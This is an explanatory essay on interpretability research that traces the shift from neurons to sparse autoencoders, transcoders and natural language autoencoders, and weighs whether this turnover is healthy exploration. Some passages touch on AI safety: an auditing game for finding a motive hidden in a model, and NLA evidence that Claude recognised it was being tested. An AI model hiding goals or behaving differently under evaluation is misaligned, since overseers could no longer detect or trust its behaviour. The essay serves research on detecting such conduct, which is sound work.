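# Whether rapid method turnover in interpretability is healthy exploration or a sign of missing foundations

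## Interpretability methods and two explanations of their turnover

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. Developers choose a training procedure that sets a network's millions or billions of numerical weights, rather than writing the system line by line. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Much of the work is motivated by safety, because someone who could read a model's internal workings might catch deception that never shows in its outputs.

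The leading interpretability methods have changed every few years, from saliency maps (which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output) and studies of single neurons, to probes, and then to sparse autoencoders and their successors. These methods differ largely in what they treat as the basic unit of a network. Some researchers think the turnover shows a young field trying out methods and keeping the better ones, while others think the field keeps starting again because nothing it has produced is reliable enough to build on.

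### What the methods look at

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with one layer of 512 hidden units, so every token it reads (a word or a piece of one) produces 512 activations there. Each unit is a neuron, with one activation value for each position in the input. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one particular angle. The researchers tested their understanding by setting the weights of a curve detector by hand and checking that it behaved much like the original.

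A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents internally, such as "this text is in Arabic script". The field has not agreed on a stricter definition. Researchers also use the word for the direction that represents the property, where a direction is a fixed combination of neurons in a layer.

Neurons often don't correspond to single features. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and one in Bricken's language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons make it hard to trace a computation from neuron to neuron. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

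The leading hypothesis about why this happens is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in its activations. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a fairly pure car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Because cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

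Superposition, though, is only one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. Bricken and colleagues give a small counterexample, a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and assigns equal probability to the other three tokens in the remaining contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition. In 2026, researchers reopened the argument over how much superposition explains.

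Two further tools, probes and steering vectors, work directly on activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from them, such as the length of the sentence the model is processing. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat inferring use from presence as one of the field's recurring errors. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change behaviour. Bricken and colleagues did something similar when they gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10 to continue and held its Arabic-script feature at the highest value they had observed. The model's continuations shifted in line with their interpretation of the feature.

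### The sparse autoencoder in full

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If superposition is right, it should recover the features that neurons mix together. Write x for the activations of one layer on one token. The SAE computes a code h, and from the code a reconstruction x̂:

h = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vh + c

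Here W and V are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and f is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The code h is longer than x. Each column of V is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of h is the amount of that feature present. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to make the following loss small on average over many inputs:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

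The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values in h times a constant λ that the researcher picks. The columns of V have length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking h and enlarging V to match. Bricken and colleagues also subtract c from x before encoding, which is equivalent to using a different b. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with codes of between 512 and 131,072 entries, and focused on one with 4,096.

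A tiny invented case shows the loss at work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the text has three features: Korean, citations and web requests. Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), so both neurons are polysemantic, each responding to web requests and to one other thing. These three directions are the columns of V, and they also serve as the rows of W. Set c to zero and λ to 0.5. Now a web request arrives with activations x = (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the third direction, and Wx comes to (1.2, 1.6, 2). Three choices of b give three codes:

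| b | Code h | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −2) | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| (−2, −2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (−2, −2, −0.25) | (0, 0, 1.75) | (1.05, 1.4) | 0.0625 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |

The top two rows both reproduce the activations exactly. One wrongly describes the input as Korean plus citations, and the other correctly describes it as a web request. The penalty favours the correct description because it needs a smaller total. But the bottom row scores even better by understating the feature, giving 1.75 where the true amount is 2. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes this shrinkage as a general bias of the penalty that makes the recovered features less faithful.

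The loss also doesn't always determine a unique code. If V has a fourth column identical to the third, the codes (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have exactly the same loss, though the first has one web-request feature and the second has two. The equations don't determine which is the real unit, so two training runs can split the same activations differently and score equally well.

### Turnover, accumulation and validated primitives

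Method turnover is the replacement of a field's leading research method by another, whether or not anyone has shown that the old one fails. The old method can remain in use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses essentially the encoder and decoder above, well after part of the field had moved on. The amount of turnover also depends on what counts as a new method. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, lists variants with five other activation functions and three other loss functions. Turnover looks very rapid if each of these counts as a new method, but the field looks fairly settled if everything that learns a sparse dictionary counts as a single method.

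Accumulation means that later work can rely on earlier tools or findings without establishing them again. It depends on validated primitives, which are basic units, measurements or operations that have passed agreed tests. The biological cell is one example, since someone counting white blood cells for cancer research does not first have to argue that cells exist.

It is less clear what would count in interpretability. The Arabic-script feature is a reasonable candidate. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. These tests are sensible, but Bricken and colleagues devised them themselves, and the field has not agreed on them. They also say they chose the features in this part of the paper for being easy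 to analyse. They looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory.

### Exploration or missing foundations

The most direct case for healthy exploration comes from Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and Adam Jermyn. Their *Reflections on Qualitative Research* argues that interpretability is an early science with no established paradigm, where even whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features is open to debate. A mature field can design an experiment to decide between two known hypotheses, but a nineteenth-century physicist could not have tested the right explanation of the Sun's energy, because nuclear physics was still unknown. On this view, a field that settled early on one unit of analysis and one metric would get very good at measuring the wrong thing. Olah and Jermyn give an example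 from their own work, in which summary statistics for a new way of training dictionaries looked promising until they inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

Changing the unit of study can itself be progress. Hu and colleagues trace how neuroscientists moved from studying single selective neurons to codes spread over populations, and then to how population activity changes over time. Each step broke a broad question, such as how the brain recognises objects, into narrower ones, each with its own suitable unit of study. Methods may also need time to prove useful. Olah and colleagues point out that microscopes made little headway as a scientific tool for around fifty years before Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* showed what they were good for.

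Zach Furman argues the opposing view, that the foundations are missing, in *Zach Furman's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Furman writes that saliency maps, neuron studies and SAEs each surged and then stalled when follow-up work showed the insight to be mostly noise, easy to fake, or true only in hand-picked cases. Researchers then spend their time debunking old results instead of building on them. Furman attributes this to habits borrowed from people who build AI models, who can iterate quickly on weak evidence because public benchmarks weed out bad ideas. Interpretability has no such filter. As a warning, Furman cites a study that applied standard neuroscience techniques to the 6502 microprocessor, a chip that engineers understand completely. The techniques produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip works.

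Others think the missing foundations are conceptual. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the central problem is that the same evidence often fits several incompatible explanations, as it did with the duplicated column above. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues extend the complaint to the study of AI explanations in general, where people produce explanations and then discard them without acting on them. If the problem is conceptual, a new method will have the same weakness as the old one and be replaced in turn.

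Olah, Jermyn and Furman agree on a lot. None of them thinks an existing metric can show whether a researcher has understood a network, and Furman asks only for researchers to build their own guardrails, not for a leaderboard. Furman also concedes in a footnote that the post is a bit harsh and that SAEs may still hold some promise. They disagree about whether a method that falls out of favor leaves behind a better question and some lasting findings, or very little.

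Both explanations can also be partly true. The field might drop one method for good reasons and the next because fashion changed, or it might keep building on its tools while replacing its claims about basic units. *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* takes roughly this mixed position. It describes the 2021 mathematical framework for splitting a transformer (the design behind current language models) into separate functions as a sound but insufficient building block. It also argues that the hypotheses that features are directions and that they sit in superposition are too loose to support a theory.

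Some turnover may have little to do with either explanation. The models under study keep changing. Researchers could not study attention, the operation by which a transformer relates the words in a text, until networks used it, and the research programme that began with InceptionV1 switched from vision to language in 2021. Careers also matter. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes financial and social incentives that led established language researchers to adopt the "mechanistic" label for their work. Rewards for novelty would similarly favour a new method over a careful check of an old one. Safety needs change too. A team that once wanted a full account of a small model may now need a way to detect problems in a deployed one, and could reasonably drop a method that suits only the first task.

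### Four questions that separate them

**Do successors win on shared tests?** A shared test is a task with an agreed score on which different methods can be compared. If the field is finding better tools, a new leading method should usually beat the one it displaced on a task both are used for. If methods lead because they are fashionable, this should happen much less often. SAEBench only partly meets the need, since a benchmark for SAEs can rank one SAE above another without showing that either beats a probe. The score also has to track what people care about, and Olah and Jermyn's statistics did not. Barez and colleagues were still proposing a unified framework for evaluating claims in November 2026, so the field is some way from agreeing on scores.

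Some old findings clearly survive when restated in a new method's terms. Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron that best tracked their Arabic-script feature and found one that responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An earlier description of that neuron's behavior would still be correct, and superposition offers a reason for the mixture. A given passage is usually in only one language, so languages can share neurons with little interference. Other findings were forgotten and had to be made again. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers had studied the internals of language models since at least 2016, but the newer community that arrived from computer vision often reinvented their methods and rediscovered their results. Rediscovery has some value as independent confirmation, but it repeats work that cumulative research is supposed to make unnecessary.

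Whether turnover is healthy depends partly on whether the reasons for dropping a method hold up. Many probes, used without proper controls, appeared to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones. This was a serious failure of a null test, a run of the method where there is nothing to find. The fault was mostly in the experimental design, however, and researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. A field also learns little from a method's fault if the replacement shares it. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that SAEs inherit a central criticism of probing, the lack of evidence that the network uses what the method finds.

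To test whether features recur across training runs, Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start and trained a new SAE on it. They found a matching Arabic-script feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the first. That result is impressive, but it covers one hand-picked feature. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which individual features may be unstable across separately trained SAEs, while the subspaces they occupy (all the combinations of a group of directions) can be reproduced. If that holds generally, the single feature is a poor basic unit of analysis and the subspace may be a better one.

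Agreement between training runs doesn't prove that a feature reflects something real in the model either. In a replication that appeared alongside Bricken's paper, more than half the features hardly ever fired. Nearly all of these shared one direction, which recurred under different random seeds. The replicator took this as a sign of something real in the model, but could not say what it was. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar cluster of rarely active features and thought it was an artefact of training the autoencoder.

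### How little turnover shows by itself

These questions matter more than the number of methods that have come and gone. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations by a factor equal to its probability under one divided by its probability under the other, and most young fields probably change methods often whether or not their foundations are sound. Other parts of AI have also changed methods often. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* notes that generating text was once a niche topic, and that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, went from deeply unfashionable to dominant almost overnight in 2022.

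Suppose, purely for illustration, that rapid turnover has a probability of 0.90 if the field is exploring healthily and 0.95 if it lacks foundations. Seeing turnover then multiplies the odds in favour of missing foundations by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who thought missing foundations 50% likely would move to 51%. Even five turnovers, counted as if they were independent, would move that person only to 57%.

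Now suppose that a new method beats its predecessor on a valid shared test, and that the probability of this result is 0.7 under healthy exploration and 0.3 under missing foundations (these numbers are also illustrative). The result multiplies the odds of exploration by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so the same person goes from 50% to 70% confidence in exploration. If the new method failed to win, the odds would move just as far the other way.

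This result depends heavily on the test being valid. Suppose there is only an even chance that the test measures what it should, and that on a bad test the newer method wins half the time whichever explanation is true. The probabilities of a win then become 0.6 and 0.4, the factor falls to 1.5, and the person who began at 50% ends at 60%.

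## The record: which methods replaced which, and why

Between 2020 and 2026, the leading methods moved from neurons to learned directions, and then began to move to written descriptions. Only some of the new methods were compared with the old ones before researchers switched.

### Neurons and circuits in image models, 2020

In 2020 most interpretability research tried to give one simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues proposed studying individual neurons and the weights connecting them instead. They called a small group of connected features a circuit, and claimed that the same features and circuits form in many different networks.

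Olah and colleagues' best example is still the curve detector. In InceptionV1, a 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a more sophisticated one in a later layer. When both detect curves at the same angle, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, so the later neuron responds when the earlier one finds short pieces of curve in the right places. Early detectors for the opposite angle suppress it through negative weights. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves. In one test, they rotated an image until one neuron stopped responding and the next in the family took over. They had much less evidence that features recur across networks, and called it anecdotal.

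They also called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge" for the approach, a problem that later led researchers away from neurons. They hoped either to unfold a network into one with pure features or to train networks without such neurons. Doubts about whether neurons are the right units for understanding networks were already familiar, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes earlier work that raised them.

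Nobody refuted the findings on curve detectors, but studying single neurons became harder when researchers turned to language models, where neurons with a single clear meaning seemed rare. Olah and colleagues had defined a feature as a direction from the start, and often worked with single neurons because it was convenient. The later move to other directions therefore changed what researchers studied more than it changed the underlying theory.

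### The turn to superposition, 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to show that a network really can store more features than it has dimensions. They generated artificial inputs x, in which each feature is zero most of the time, and trained a small network to compress them into a shorter list h and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

A network can store two features in a single hidden number, h, and recover them exactly as long as they don't appear at the same time. For example, let W be (1, −1) and b be zero. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is absent, h is 0.8 and Wᵀh is (0.8, −0.8). The ReLU turns the negative number into zero, so the output matches the input. If the features are 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), so both values are wrong.

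Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p and, when present, takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected squared error from sharing is then p²/3. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the other gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is four times worse when both features are always present (0.33 against 0.08), but about nineteen times better when each is present 5% of the time (0.0008 against 0.016). The two errors are equal at p = 4/7.

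The trained networks followed this pattern. With 20 features and five hidden dimensions, a network given dense inputs stored only the five most important features. As the inputs became sparser, networks with a ReLU began to store extra features, at first in opposite pairs like the one above, while networks without the ReLU never did.

The evidence about real networks was much weaker. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They noted that the toy networks, like real ones, contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as monosemantic ones. But those observations of real networks prompted the hypothesis, so they are only a weak test of it.

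This step gave the field a new diagnosis but no new tool. It did suggest things to try, including building networks without superposition. In June 2022 Anthropic published an activation function that increased the share of neurons that seemed understandable. Bricken and colleagues later went further and trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons still had mixed meanings, for the reason their one-neuron example illustrates. They concluded that the approach could not work and abandoned it. This is probably the period's clearest case of researchers dropping an idea because an experiment went against it.

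### Sparse autoencoders, 2023

Two groups published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023, but the method was not new. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that the task is the same as sparse dictionary learning, a problem from the 1990s, and that a 2021 paper had already applied dictionary learning to a language model. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic algorithms, then settled on the SAE, a weaker one, because it could handle billions of activations and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features the network itself could not use.

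*Towards Monosemanticity* compared its features with neurons in a blind test. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated how interpretable 162 units were without knowing which were features and which were neurons. He rated 412 ranges of activation strength across these units, because many neurons seem interpretable when judged only by the inputs that activate them most. On a scale where anything above 8 was quite interpretable, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. In another test, Claude wrote a description of each unit and used it to guess which tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%.

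The new method's features outperformed neurons, with some qualifications. The method's developers ran the comparison, one of them did the human ratings, and the model had a single layer. The tests also measured how easy the units are to describe, not whether features let someone do anything that neurons don't. Still, this evidence is better than the evidence for most later changes of method.

### The SAE boom and its end

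In May 2024 Anthropic reported features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. It also briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified the matching feature. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who works on rival methods, dates the SAE boom from roughly May 23, 2024 to March 26, 2025. Potts writes that during those ten months people used "mech-interp" to mean only SAEs, and junior researchers were baffled to hear that other approaches existed.

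On August 5, 2024, Potts posted, "The rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature to me", and added that SAEs had no record of empirical successes to justify focusing on them exclusively. Potts also objected that the Golden Gate work did not compare the feature with a strong baseline, such as prompting the model.

Potts has a stake in the matter, having helped create AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs steered models less well than simple baselines, and admits to some sour grapes about how much attention Anthropic's ideas get. But the warning came more than seven months before the retreat, so it can't be hindsight. It also has support from a defender of SAEs. Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes much of their popularity to the charisma of Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, and to the number of young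 people Nanda was mentoring. Neither account attributes the field's convergence on SAEs to test results.

Potts's second, more serious claim is that most negative evaluations carried little weight until influential people inside the SAE movement made them. Attitudes then changed abruptly, and Potts thinks the collapse was as irrational as the boom. Garriga-Alonso gives a similar chronology. One group had already left SAEs for theoretical reasons, and another had reported that SAEs with automated labels seemed to work about as well on random networks as on trained ones, but the turning point came only when Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that it was disappointed with SAEs and was moving to probes.

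This sequence of events looks like a field following status, but it is also compatible with a more charitable explanation. Potts estimates that reproducing one well-known public set of SAEs would cost over $200,000 in training compute alone. When outsiders got poor results, a reader could reasonably suspect a badly trained SAE, but that suspicion was much less plausible for a team with DeepMind's resources. Negative results also deserve more weight when they come from someone who had hoped for positive ones.

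Insiders had also raised doubts before March 2025. Anthropic published an update on "five hurdles" in July 2024 and, that October, a note comparing classifiers for harmful content built on SAE features with ones built on raw activations. The boom continued despite these doubts, so a leading team's public decision to stop the work seems to have mattered more.

Garriga-Alonso thinks the reaction against SAEs went too far, while conceding that they still explain only about 80% of the variance in activations and did not help in Garriga-Alonso's own research. But many of the features they find are interpretable, and a simple concept, such as whether a word begins with A, can usually be predicted well from one of them. Researchers can also account for what an SAE misses by adding an "error" term, the difference between the real activations and the SAE's reconstruction, and checking how much of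 the behaviour depends on it. If the error term matters a lot, the SAE has missed something important for that behaviour. Garriga-Alonso suspects that the result on random networks mostly reflects poor automated labelling.

The error term answers the complaint about reconstruction, because it shows researchers when not to trust the features. The case for optimism is weaker, because it is hard to say what result would count against Garriga-Alonso's hopes for a better account of how networks represent concepts or for better engineering. But the prediction that people would keep using SAEs has held up. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presented a new variety of SAE and called SAEs a valuable tool.

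### Transcoders and attribution graphs, 2025

An SAE breaks up the activations at one point in a network but doesn't show how the network computed them. A transcoder uses almost the same equations but learns to reproduce a component's output from its input, so the entries of its sparse code represent steps in a computation. A cross-layer transcoder does this for many layers together. In March 2025 Anthropic used one to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt.

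*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the best-known example of an attribution graph. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". This suggested that the model used the Texas feature to reach its answer. To test that hypothesis, the researchers suppressed the feature and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". An unchanged answer would have counted against the hypothesis.

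The graph describes the transcoder rather than the original model. Two systems can give the same outputs by different means, so a transcoder that imitates the model well may still contain parts that match nothing in it. Šekrst and Geld think the Dallas intervention reduces this worry, because the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, but doesn't remove it, because the swapped features belonged to the transcoder. Anthropic published a toy example of transcoders going wrong in July 2025, four months after the main papers. The graphs also took a lot of human effort for each prompt.

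Potts describes Anthropic as leaving SAEs behind in March 2025, the same month that DeepMind's team announced its retreat from them. DeepMind's team went back to an older method after disappointing results, whereas Anthropic applied the idea of a sparse dictionary to computations. Anthropic's step is better described as a refinement, because Anthropic was addressing a question that SAEs were not designed for and did not show that SAEs had failed.

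### Putting activations into words, 2025 and 2026

Features and graphs both need a trained person to interpret them. Several groups tried to remove this need by training language models to describe activations directly. The early systems learned from questions whose answers the researchers already knew from the text, which limited them to things that someone could label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) avoided this restriction. Slava Chalnev had independently arrived at a very similar design.

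A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation h, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average error:

L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The NLA's score is the share of variance in the activations that R(z) explains. The score is 0 if R(z) is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if R(z) matches the activations exactly.

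Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense at this task, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. They taught the verbalizer to turn each activation into the summary and the reconstructor to turn the summary into the activation. This raised the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

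The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation and receives a higher reward for those with a smaller reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the writing close to the style it had after the warm start, because the loss itself doesn't require readable English. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became gibberish even as the score improved. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

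Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their descriptions in many ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. An early version of Opus 4.6 also sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a Russian speaker, so the researchers searched for faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. This finding is strong evidence for the descriptions because the training data exist independently of any interpretability method.

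Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an auditing game, in which an AI agent tries to discover a hidden motive that researchers trained into a model. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time and agents with other tools less than 3%, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). SAEs did not reliably help. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the incriminating documents, the search worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also extended the grading rules from earlier work to credit evidence from model internals, which they had good reasons to do but which makes comparison with earlier results less direct.

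### Whether the descriptions are invented

The descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledged this and advised readers to look for recurring themes rather than rely on single claims. The problem comes from the reward, which depends only on whether the reconstructor can recover the activation. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* points out that this reward does not penalize a false description if the reconstructor can decode it. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does.

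*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One natural language autoencoder (NLA) was trained normally, and a second was given a warm start on deliberately false summaries written by Claude. After reinforcement learning, the normal NLA explained 70% of the variance and the second explained 68%, even though a judge found only 0.7% of the second one's claims to be true. For the normal NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. In a gentler experiment, "Carthage must be destroyed" was added to every summary, and training soon removed it. Reinforcement learning therefore removes text that carries no information, but it can keep a falsehood that varies regularly with the activation.

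These figures come from a small model and a small dataset. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. About 64% of its claims about themes were true, though only 24% of its claims about details were. Yet its reconstruction score, 0.61, was lower than that of the far less truthful NLA for Qwen, which suggests that the score is a poor measure of truth.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found the same combination of useful and unreliable content in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge given only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the descriptions' claims. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, unsupported claims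 and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Both results are disappointing because true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do, so one might have expected training to favour them.

A true statement can also leave the reward unchanged. Suppose an activation of length one is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor has no better single guess than before and its expected squared error stays the same. Lek and colleagues propose a reward that accounts for all the activations compatible with a description. In their tests, it limited the growth in unsupported claims.

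All these measurements compare descriptions with the input text, but an NLA is meant to reveal what is not in the text. A claim that the model is planning to write "rabbit" could be true even though the word hasn't appeared yet. One relevant test uses models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. This is encouraging, although if the activations also carry the hints, some of these descriptions could be guesses based on them.

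Claims about a model's beliefs are harder still to check. Anthropic's NLA produced signs that Claude recognised it was being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. The experiments show that the NLA detects some difference between tests and real use, but not that this difference is a belief about being tested.

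NLAs may also be at risk of a boom. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* credits the technical paper with presenting NLAs as a way to generate hypotheses, but complains that Anthropic's official video mentioned no limitations. But outside criticism has come faster this time. Anthropic released its code and several trained NLAs, and within about four months critics had used them to publish experiments like these.

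### How many replacements there were

Researchers mostly gave sensible reasons for these changes, and they published some of those reasons well in advance. Olah and colleagues described the problem of polysemantic neurons three years before researchers began using SAEs to address it. The chronology can also rule out some explanations, such as the idea that anyone abandoned neurons because the curve detectors had turned out to be wrong.

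The record is much less informative about causes. The people who built each new method also wrote most of the explanations of why the field needed it, and the main critic of the SAE boom works on competing methods. Model size, the number of young researchers and publicity all changed in 2024, among other things, and nobody can rerun the year to isolate the effect of each. With so few replacements to study, misjudging one would also change the overall picture considerably.

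A reasonable way to count replacements is to count changes in the basic unit of explanation. There have been two since researchers took up neurons in 2020: from neurons to learned dictionaries, and from dictionaries to written descriptions. The second is recent and far from complete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on older methods, SAE features and attribution graphs, to check what their NLA produced. NLAs are also trained to reconstruct activations, as SAEs are, and share the weakness that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct description. Researchers are already refining NLAs, and *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a natural language version of the transcoder. The field has also returned to earlier methods, with DeepMind's team going back to probes in 2025 and some researchers going back to neurons in 2026.

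| Step | Problem that prompted it | Evidence at the time | Fate of the older method | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and circuits (2020) | Explanations of whole networks were too coarse | Detailed cases, especially curve detectors | Left by this group without a direct comparison | New unit |
| Superposition (2022) | Polysemantic neurons | Toy networks | Neurons lost favour as units | New hypothesis, no new tool |
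| SAEs (2023) | Superposition | Blind ratings and automated tests on a one-layer model | Neurons outperformed on ease of description | Replacement |
| Transcoders and attribution graphs (2025) | SAEs do not show how features interact | Case studies with interventions | SAEs still in use | Refinement |
| NLAs (2026) | Features and graphs need expert readers | Case studies and an auditing game | SAEs outperformed in that game, still used as a check | Partial replacement |

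## What philosophy of science says about an early field

Defenders of the turnover often call interpretability pre-paradigmatic. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which describes how fields settle on shared ideas and later abandon them. Kuhn's account explains why an early field would change methods often, but it is less clear that it justifies the changes.

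### Kuhn's stages

According to Kuhn, a field usually begins with rival schools. Before Newton, some people who studied light thought it consisted of particles coming off objects, others that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that the eye itself sent something out. Because they shared no starting point, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Kuhn considered these people scientists but thought their combined work was something less than science.

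This stage ends when a field acquires a paradigm. Kuhn used the word in several senses, but the central one is an achievement impressive enough to win over most of the rival schools and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to work on. Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity, which could explain the Leyden jar (an early device for storing charge), became such a paradigm in the mid-eighteenth century. In the normal science that follows a paradigm, researchers take the basics for granted, solve the puzzles it raises, and write short papers for colleagues instead of books that start from first principles.

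Normal science also turns up anomalies, results that the paradigm gave no reason to expect. Researchers eventually explain most of them and put others aside. If an important anomaly resists explanation for long enough, the field enters a crisis, in which people propose competing versions of the theory and argue about fundamentals again. A crisis can end with researchers solving the problem within the old paradigm or with a new paradigm replacing it. Kuhn insisted that scientists don't give up a paradigm until they have another to replace it, and that the new one usually can't answer some questions that the old one could.

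On this account, basic methods should change often among rival schools and during a crisis, and rarely during normal science.

### Whether being early excuses turnover

Olah and colleagues applied Kuhn's ideas to interpretability in March 2020. They saw no consensus on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results, and quoted the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, who doubted that the field even had the right definitions. They noted that researchers struggle to be productive without a paradigm. To address this, they suggested studying circuits small enough for claims about them to be clearly true or false. Someone who understands a circuit, for example, should be able to predict what will happen when its weights are edited. They hoped that circuits could become a kind of foundation for the field.

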